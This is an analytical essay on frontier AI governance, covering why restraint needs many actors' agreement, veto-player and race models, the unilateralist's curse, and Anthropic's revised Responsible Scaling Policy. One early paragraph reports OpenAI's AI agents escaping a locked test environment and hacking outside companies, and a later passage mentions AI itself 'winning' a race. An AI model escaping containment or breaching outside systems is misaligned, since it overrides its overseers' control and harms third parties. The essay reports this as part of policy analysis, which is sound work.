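# Why slowing frontier AI needs many actors' agreement when continuing needs only one

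## The argument and its premises

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A few companies do most of that work. In September 2026 the heads of the largest said publicly that capabilities are improving too fast and that none of them can slow down alone, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?*. Part of the difficulty is that an effective slowdown seems to need the agreement of rival companies, legislatures and foreign governments, while a developer that wants to continue needs, on the face of it, nobody's permission. If that is right, frontier development will tend to continue in a world where many independent bodies share authority over AI.

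In June 2026, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark considered what should happen if AI systems become able to design and train their own successors (recursive self-improvement). One laboratory could pause immediately, they wrote, but this would accomplish "much less" than a joint pause because it would mainly change which company is in front. A meaningful pause would require several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

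AI companies do sometimes pause alone. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI did not need its rivals' agreement to pause, and they remained free to continue training.

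### What developers do, and what restraint would limit

Building a frontier model takes engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing the training run) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting the results). Both depend on compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) explains that three uses compete for a laboratory's chips: serving paying customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. Training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Sums this large keep the number of developers small. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without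 human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) names OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta as Anthropic's competitors, and there are also developers in China.

AI now does a good deal of this work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. Limiting how developers may use a finished model inside the company can therefore slow the development of the next one, even if the public notices no delay.

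Restraint is any deliberate limit on how fast or how far frontier development goes. It comes in several strengths.

- **A delay before release.** A finished model waits while somebody examines it. Under a US executive order of June 2026, developers may give the federal government confidential access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the government had cut the period from 90 days, according to the Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy scholars. Training can continue in the meantime.
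- **A safety condition.** Work proceeds until it crosses a stated threshold, and then something has to change. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes thresholds for automated AI research. Once a developer passed one, incentives would steer its resources away from the risky activity and towards safety research or towards spreading the capabilities that already exist.
- **A speed limit.** Development goes on more slowly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed one version in November 2026: for perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly stronger model to improve future models.
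- **A pause.** Improvement stops for a time. The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a mandatory temporary pause that also covers models a company keeps to itself. A regulator could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on running existing models.
- **A ban.** Developers may not build systems beyond a certain level at all, perhaps for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a proposal of this kind. The machinery for such a regime, as *The Closing Window* (2026) lays it out, includes limits on training compute, monitored data centres for all large clusters of chips, close tracking of chip production, and restrictions on some research.

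A company can adopt almost any of these for itself, but it cannot adopt them for anyone else. The difference shows in the waiting periods. Anthropic's own is 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called a very substantial delay because American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart. The mathematician Olle Häggström was unimpressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculated that if six more generations of models remain before humans lose control, a 14-day wait for each would add 84 days in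 all.

### Dispersed authority and the collective-action problem

Authority is dispersed, or what political scientists also call polycentric, when many independent bodies each decide part of a matter and none commands the rest. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) traces the idea to Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, and to Elinor Ostrom's later work, which offered polycentric governance as an alternative to both central state provision and a pure market. Frontier AI fits the description well. Company boards decide what to train. The US Congress, the American states, the European Union and the Chinese government each make rules for their own territory, and none can give orders to the others.

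Many scholars think well of polycentric governance. Overlapping jurisdictions can try different rules and find out sooner what works. Dispersed veto points, the stages at which somebody can stop a proposal, also make it harder for one interest to capture the whole system. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) lists both advantages. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) presents polycentric governance as the practical option, because global coordination is unrealistic while states distrust each other and disagree about priorities. Coordination can start with domestic schemes, bilateral agreements or groups of laboratories, and spread as trust builds. The argument that dispersion disfavours restraint therefore concerns one particular failing of an arrangement with real merits.

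A collective-action problem is a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, yet each has a reason not to. In the simplest case, two laboratories would each rather both slow down than both race. But each would most like to race while the other slows, and least like to slow alone. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this two-player case the prisoner's dilemma. The problem is harder to escape with more players, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) counts many in AI: laboratories, technology companies, universities, nations and open-source communities. This can happen without anyone being reckless. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that each company can slow only its own work, so all of them, in presumed good faith, move faster than any thinks wise.

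A collective-action problem is about incentives, while dispersed authority is about who gets to decide. The usual remedy for a collective-action problem is a common authority: fishing crews who would each take too much will accept a quota if the government applies it to every boat. In AI, the authority to impose a limit is split among many bodies, and governments are in much the same position toward one another as the companies are, so a problem about competing laboratories becomes a problem about institutions.

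### The six premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A capable developer can continue without others' consent.
2. A slowdown works only if nearly all capable developers join it.
3. Binding nearly all of them requires the consent of many independent authorities.
4. Each added consent makes a departure from the status quo less likely.
5. The status quo is continued development.
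6. A concentrated authority would use its power to restrain.

Therefore, dispersing authority makes restraint less likely.

The first premise is empirical, and its truth depends on what the law allows and on whether suppliers of chips, electricity and money can refuse.

The claim that nearly all capable developers must join is also empirical, though it depends heavily on what "works" and "nearly all" mean. Advocates and sceptics of a slowdown both accept some version of it. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote in a September 2026 letter that coordinated pacing is likely the only mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). The Internet Governance Project, which opposes a pause, holds that a moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) starts with a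 smaller group, the NATO members and China, and leaves some less capable states outside the agreement at first, though probably under pressure to sign. Gan cites two estimates by the AI Futures Project, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's frontier stopped moving. By those figures, one country acting alone could hold back for about a year before it lost the lead. Whether such a slowdown "works" depends on what people could do in that year.

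The premise about many authorities describes the world's current institutions. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* points out that no treaty obliges the relevant companies and governments to accept the same limits at the same time. An analyst writing for the Council on Foreign Relations described Anthropic's proposal as an extremely complex process of arms control. The premise could become false, because a treaty body with binding powers would reduce the number of consents that each later measure needs, though states would first have to agree to create it.

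The premise about added consents is mostly conceptual. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for an actor whose agreement is needed for a change. If a proposal and everyone's opinions stay fixed, adding another veto player can never make the proposal more likely to pass, and it makes passage less likely whenever the new player might refuse something that the others accept. For example, if ten bodies must all agree, and each independently agrees with probability 0.9, the chance of success is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. But if the ten bodies always think alike, the chance stays at 90 percent. How closely the opinions of real legislatures and governments move together is an empirical question.

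Calling continued development the status quo relies on both a definition and a fact. The status quo here is the policy that stays in force if nobody agrees on anything new, even as the technology keeps changing. Whether that policy permits continued development still has to be checked. The answer matters because requiring more actors to consent to a change protects whatever policy is already in place. If a jurisdiction's law already forbade training above some threshold without a licence, the same vetoes would protect that restriction, and developers would need many actors' agreement to lift it.

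People who make this argument usually leave the last premise unstated, perhaps because it seems obvious, but the conclusion does not follow without it. The earlier premises imply at most that restraint is hard to get when authority is dispersed. The conclusion compares dispersed with concentrated authority, so it also needs a claim about the concentrated case. A concentrated authority could just as well use its power to build advanced AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers both a global halt and a "US National Project" that develops it under central control.

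As worded, the premise is also stronger than necessary. A single authority doesn't have to be certain to choose restraint, only more likely to do so than the many bodies are to agree on it. In the example with ten independent bodies, a single authority with an even chance of choosing restraint would be more likely to choose it than they would be to agree on it, while one with a 20 percent chance would be less likely. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on the motives of whoever would hold the power, which can't be determined by counting vetoes.

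### Whether restraint is harder, and whether it is better

None of the six premises is that restraint would be good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". These are two claims, that no one could bring about a stop or pause and that no one should want one, and a person can hold either without the other.

Those who think a pause is undesirable have serious reasons. One is that it could mean losing AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Another is that a halt in democratic countries might hand the lead to authoritarian states. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders will shape the rules and norms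 that govern it. The Internet Governance Project says an effective pause would involve systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide. Some people also see little danger in AI. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not really see the cause for concern.

The answer may also depend on the form of restraint. Amodei rejects a pause and asks for a speed limit. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. One can want that option without wanting to use it today. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* favors trying hard to gain the ability to restrain, but grants that the trade-offs could count against using it.

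Someone who thinks restraint would be a mistake can accept all six premises and welcome the conclusion, since in their view the many vetoes would be blocking a bad policy.

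## When one developer can proceed and all must refrain

Whether a slowdown needs nearly every capable developer depends on how their efforts combine. Economists have studied that question for public goods, which benefit everyone, including people who did nothing to provide them. They traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two alternatives. Under a best-shot rule, the supply equals the largest single contribution. Under a weakest-link rule, it equals the smallest, so any one contributor can limit the supply for everyone.

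The economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods in a similar way in the book *Why Cooperate?*, which Anomaly (2009) reviewed. Deflecting an asteroid takes a "single best effort" because one country can do it and protect everyone. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link good because every country has to eliminate the disease. Slowing climate change falls in between. It depends on the total effort, so it can succeed without Monaco, which emits too little to matter.

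Like the asteroid defence, a new AI capability exists once the best developer has built it, however many others failed or declined to try. This is equally true of dangerous capabilities. Restraint is like polio eradication, because it depends on the developer who does the least. If four equally capable developers hold off for a year and a fifth holds off for two months, the world gets only two months of delay.

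The comparison with polio is flawed, though, because AI companies can profit from abandoning restraint. Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributors undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods more. That makes sense if contributing is only a burden, since nobody can rely on others' efforts when their own shortfall reduces what everyone gets. By that reasoning, restraint should be fairly easy to get and new capabilities should be scarce. In AI, private incentives reverse this, because a company can sell a new capability, and a company that breaks a pause can win its rivals' customers. Barrett puts bans and nuclear non-proliferation in a separate class, "mutual restraint", in a table reproduced by the research group AI Impacts (2016). Many countries have had strong reasons to want a nuclear deterrent, whereas none profits from keeping polio.

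Agreements of this kind are hard to enforce. Barrett wrote in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that because no world government can compel states, an agreement among them has to enforce itself. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did this by imposing trade sanctions on countries that refused to comply, once enough others had signed. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases covered only the 38 wealthiest countries and gave more than 150 others an incentive to free-ride. Anomaly adds that Montreal's task was easier because cheap substitutes existed for the chemicals it restricted.

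### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer cared only about the common good, one of them might still go ahead by mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this becomes more likely as more actors are able to take the step alone. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm, when many other people could have done the same and hadn't.

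Their model assumes that each of N agents can take the step alone, and that its value is the same whoever takes it. Each agent independently estimates that value and acts if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors that are not biased towards optimism. If the true value V is negative, an agent wrongly approves the step with probability p = 1 − F(−V), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors. The chance that at least one of the N agents does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly acts about 16 percent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 percent.

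Suppose five AI developers are considering a step that is in fact dangerous, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of judging it safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent, so there is a 41 percent chance that at least one proceeds. If they voted and respected the majority, the step would go ahead only if at least three of them misjudged it, which has a probability of 0.9 percent. The difference comes entirely from the decision rule, since the developers are equally fallible in both cases. Over three such steps, with each developer deciding alone, the chance that somebody proceeds at least once rises to 79 percent.

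Real developers read much of the same research, so their errors probably overlap. The more their errors overlap, the closer the chance that somebody proceeds is to 10 percent, and the less a vote would help.

The same arithmetic applies when any one actor can block a project. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr, whom the underworld would release only if everything wept for him, but one giantess refused. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has a similar power to veto a resolution. If a good project needs the approval of five bodies, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the project fails 41 percent of the time.

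For an AI pause, the two cases describe the same event, because the developer that wrongly judges a step safe also breaks the pause by taking it. A licensing system in which five regulators each had to approve every new model would have the opposite problem. Any one regulator could block a model, so too many safe and useful models would be kept off the market. The unilateralist's curse shows that a rule that lets one actor decide will produce too much of whatever that actor can bring about alone, whether that is proceeding or blocking, so it is not a general argument for caution.

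Their remedy is a "principle of conformity". People who act for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways of doing this.

- Agents can pool their evidence and reasoning before they decide. This may settle the matter, but disagreements often survive full discussion, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous step.
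- Each agent can correct its own estimate. Its decision matters only if everyone else has decided against acting, and that is evidence that it is too optimistic. In a worked example where the true value and the errors both vary with a standard deviation of 1, an agent should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two agents, and 1 when there are four.
- Agents can keep their opinions and defer in what they do. They might follow existing law, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to halt recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference the following February.

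Deference works less well when developers are in different countries. If each developer obeys its own country's law, the choice passes to countries, and the one with the highest opinion of the project is the most likely to allow it. Voting is also difficult when a participant intends to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that such a participant perhaps shouldn't get a vote. That may be fair, but a pause would need that developer's cooperation.

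### Whether acting alone usually does harm

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but doubts that it often matters, because society already has institutions that make use of individual errors or contain them. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch bad drugs. Markets depend on entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse is serious where such protection is missing, which he says is the case for small chances of enormous harm, badly regulated areas and new technologies. He puts future AI in all three categories. AI is more regulated now than it was in 2016, but no single rule binds all frontier developers.

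*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a more hostile reply. It argues that history is full of people who did good by defying those around them, such as Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis. It also argues that pressure to conform is already strong, and that a principle of conformity would add another obstacle to progress. The principle's inventors concede that following it throughout history might not have helped, which supports the essay's case.

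*The Unilateralist's Curse*, in an earlier draft (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), explains more fully why acting alone may seem to have worked well in the past. People may remember the successes better than the failures. Scholars in Galileo's time may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good by offsetting the deference, but that would be no reason to keep the bias once the deference had faded. Or humanity may have been lucky. If the outcomes of thousands of separate decisions to press ahead with science depended on the same underlying facts, those decisions are closer to a single winning bet than to a long winning streak.

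One commenter on the LessWrong essay advised readers to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". Commenters also argued that the model assumes a shared idea of the common good, which Galileo and the Church didn't have, and that some new technologies may have irreversible effects on the whole world. The point about irreversible effects seems to be the best answer for frontier AI, because the historical record can't include a mistake that left no survivors to write it. But it applies only if a step in AI development could be that bad, which is disputed.

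### Racing with full knowledge of the danger

The unilateralist's curse comes from honest error, so better information would help. A race can continue even if everyone agrees on exactly how dangerous it is, because the racers' interests conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that the development of superintelligence may suffer from both problems.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, give a simple model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so skimping on safety helps. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers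 losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε, for a loss of ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = µ/(en), or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. If µ and e are both 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity e removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 percent for five.

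The teams in this model make no errors of judgment. More information can even increase the danger, since the model's risk rises from 50 to 67 percent if the two teams learn both their own and each other's capabilities. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result. Teams compete harder if they discover they are close together, but can relax if they discover they are far apart. In the original model, reducing enmity between teams lowers the risk, and so, in most cases, does merging teams.

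*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the threat of a disaster, however large, need not make every developer stop if the disaster would hit them all whoever caused it. A developer that drops out gives up its chance of winning and still suffers if a rival's system fails. However, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a developer's interest whatever others do, partly because racing makes rivals more likely to race too.

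### How much one developer can delay

None of these models rules out that a developer can achieve something by stopping alone. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of its nearest rival and stops. The rival needs three months to reach the same level and then sets the frontier, so every later advance arrives three months late. Slowing down instead causes the same total delay. At half speed, for example, the leader stays in front for six months and makes three months' worth of progress, so the frontier again ends up three months behind schedule. The total delay a leader can cause is therefore fixed by the size of its lead. A group that stops together can delay the frontier by its lead over the best developer outside the group.

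More exactly, premise 2 is that if developers outside the agreement keep their old pace, delaying the frontier by a given number of months requires every developer less than that many months behind to take part.

A single company that stops alone can currently delay frontier AI only a little, and often not at all. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, at 55, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53. If delay is measured by a company's lead, OpenAI or Google would have caused none by stopping alone then, because neither was in front.

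A group of developers that stops together can delay the frontier longer than one developer can. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared proprietary models with open-weight ones, which anybody can download, on an index designed for comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. If the makers of all the better proprietary models had stopped that day and Moonshot had continued at its usual speed, the frontier would have been delayed by about three months.

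That estimate is rough. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Since developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen, the longer figure may be closer to the real difference in ability. All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Moonshot may also have a better model it hasn't released.

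The delay would be longer if the followers slowed down too. Some might slow down unintentionally, because they learn from whoever is ahead. This may be why the AI Futures Project estimates a catch-up time of about a year, which is longer than the rival's present lag. Others might choose to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop for good, where further development raises both profits and the risk of a disaster that would ruin them both. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop as well. If each takes long enough to find out, both may race until disaster occurs.

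*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a speed g, a fraction of the fastest possible development speed, and the danger begins when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the hazard, roughly the rate at which racing causes disaster.

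- Below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that are level with each other cannot sustain a joint slowdown, because either would gain by breaking away.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, firms may end up racing or pacing themselves, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, a leader gains by holding back for a short time even if its rival never does.

In one worked case, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard of 0.9 falls between them. A leader that waits for a rival who never slows down, and then resumes racing, earns 0.3396, about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing all along. If the rival also slowed down in response, the leader would do better by waiting. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds a similar range of outcomes for countries, including one in which the frontrunner pauses out of fear of catastrophe while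 the laggard keeps racing.

These models assume two players who calculate correctly, and they don't establish how dangerous AI is or which case applies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence on how people behave. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. Their choices depended on what their opponent did and their fear of falling behind, as well as their appetite for risk. A leader's caution might therefore spread, although a follower is already behind and might take the risk anyway. In the experiment, the risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could hit everyone.

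One developer's pause can also reduce danger without delaying the frontier. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the risk depends on the most advanced developer, but some risks depend on how many developers are doing dangerous work. If five laboratories each have an independent 2 percent chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident is 9.6 percent. If one of them stops, it falls to 7.8 percent. For accidents like these, restraint is more like cutting emissions than eradicating polio, because each developer that joins reduces the risk.

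Premise 2 is too strong as a general claim, but it becomes more accurate as the intended delay gets longer. Judging by the public figures, a delay of a few months might require only the companies with the best proprietary models to refrain. A year's delay would also require Moonshot, Amazon and probably others to refrain. A ban lasting decades would require this of everyone who could build such a system in that time, which depends partly on who can get the chips.

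## Why developers make restraint conditional on their rivals

A developer that stops alone can delay the frontier only by the length of its lead, so it needs its rivals to join in if it wants a longer delay. It can invite them with a conditional commitment, a promise to slow down or take precautions if specified others do the same. The effect of such a promise depends on how the rivals would respond if they believed it.

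### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose laboratories A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The prisoner's dilemma might look like this:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets one point more by racing. So A races even if A is certain that B will slow down, and B does the same. Better information about each other won't get them to slow down. The payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty for racing.

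In the assurance game, each laboratory would rather slow down alongside a rival than race ahead of one that has slowed down. Its leaders might think, for example, that racing could end in disaster.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will slow down with probability p, slowing down earns A 1 + 3p on average and racing earns 2 + p, so A should slow down if p is above one half. Trusted information that B is slowing down is therefore enough for A to slow down too. Without it, both may race although neither wants to. The worse it is to be left behind, the more trust A needs. If slowing down alone is worth −2 instead of 1, A has to be more than 80 percent sure that B will slow down.

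Whether developers face an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on how dangerous they think racing is, much as the outcome in Fudenberg and Koh's second model depends on the hazard. If two developers disagree about the danger, A may have the payoffs of an assurance game while B has those of a prisoner's dilemma. B then races whatever A does, and A, knowing this, races too.

### Repeated play, and a race that ends

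Cooperation is possible even in the prisoner's dilemma if the players meet repeatedly. Suppose each laboratory slows down as long as the other does, and races forever after any breach. Keeping the bargain earns 3 in every round, while breaking it earns 4 once and 2 in each later round. If δ is the chance of another round, the expected total is 3/(1 − δ) for keeping the bargain and 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ) for breaking it. A laboratory therefore does at least as well by keeping the bargain if δ is at least one half. The folk theorem generalizes this result.

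The online essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that a race to superintelligence destroys this support for cooperation. Whoever first passes some threshold of capability could improve so fast that everyone else gives up, leaving no later rounds in which to punish them for cheating. The real difficulty is that a player can win and end the game by cheating. The essay is wrong to require some chance that the game lasts forever, since cooperation can survive a constant risk that it ends.

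Suppose that, with a 90 percent chance of another round, keeping the bargain is worth 30 to a developer and an ordinary breach is worth 22. If a breach could win the race outright, and winning is worth 100, the developer does better by breaching once the chance of winning is just over 10 percent.

A commenter on the essay replied that whoever cheats may lose too, because the winner could be the AI rather than any country or person. If the chance of reaching the threshold by cheating is 20 percent, but the resulting system has more than a 38 percent chance of ruining its maker (a payoff of 0), cheating is no longer worthwhile. The author answered that a pause would then tempt the most reckless developers to cheat, since they worry least about such an outcome. This seems right, and it means that an agreement has to restrain even the least worried developer able to break it.

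### The change in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The best-documented case of a company making its restraint conditional is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to comply with the matching safety procedures (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026).

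Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has always had an escape clause. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, explain that in 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version was broader and said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

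Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic now lists safeguards that it will apply whatever its competitors do, and stronger ones that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone. Its reason is a collective-action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports.

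Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced the change. Its tests could no longer support a strong argument that its models posed little biological risk, but they didn't show that the risk was high, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had become less interested in regulation. Some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND had described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, which it said was not currently achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

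Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's default has also changed. It used to start from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals lacked them. Now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. So when Anthropic is unsure what its rivals are doing, it is now free to continue, whereas before the stricter rule would have stayed in place.

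An appendix to the policy describes three scenarios in which Anthropic commits to do more because of its competitors' position. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that help to double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
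- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection. It will delay its own work until it can.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it. It doesn't promise any delay.

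Neither promise to delay would apply if Anthropic had several close rivals and not all of them were careful, which is a fair description of 2026. One promise requires clear evidence that nobody will soon catch up, and it is hard to see how a company with a lead as small as Anthropic's in October 2026 could have it. The other, to match careful competitors, requires all of them to be careful, so a single careless or secretive one suspends it. Anthropic does say that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

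Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes the appendix in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) as an attempt to signal intentions, and says that solving a coordination problem would need a different mechanism. Anthropic often can't tell what safeguards its competitors have or how capable their internal models are, so a firmer promise could commit it to a costly pause that nobody thinks is wise.

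Karnofsky also denies that today's race is a prisoner's dilemma, a term he uses for a world in which every company wishes it could be more careful. His reason is that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same, so his objection depends on some companies not wishing they could be more careful. If some would rather have everyone race than have everyone slow down, no conditional promise will attract them, and only compulsion could make them stop.

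### Reactions to the change

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to view it more favorably. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny, and actually pausing might have prompted governments to act, whereas a report disclosing high risk will do neither. But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer honesty about that to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also value its new Risk Reports, which cover models used only inside the company. They argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, and that it could also have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

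Other critics were angrier. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. He also thinks that policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it. Mowshowitz objects that the old exception applied when a competitor had already gone ahead or was about to, so Anthropic would add little to the danger. Under the new version, Anthropic may be the first to cross a dangerous threshold.

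Mowshowitz adds that breaking promises makes later coordination harder, between laboratories and with governments. This seems to me the most damaging criticism, because the players in an assurance game lack only trust. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but notes that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy.

### Conditional offers during 2026

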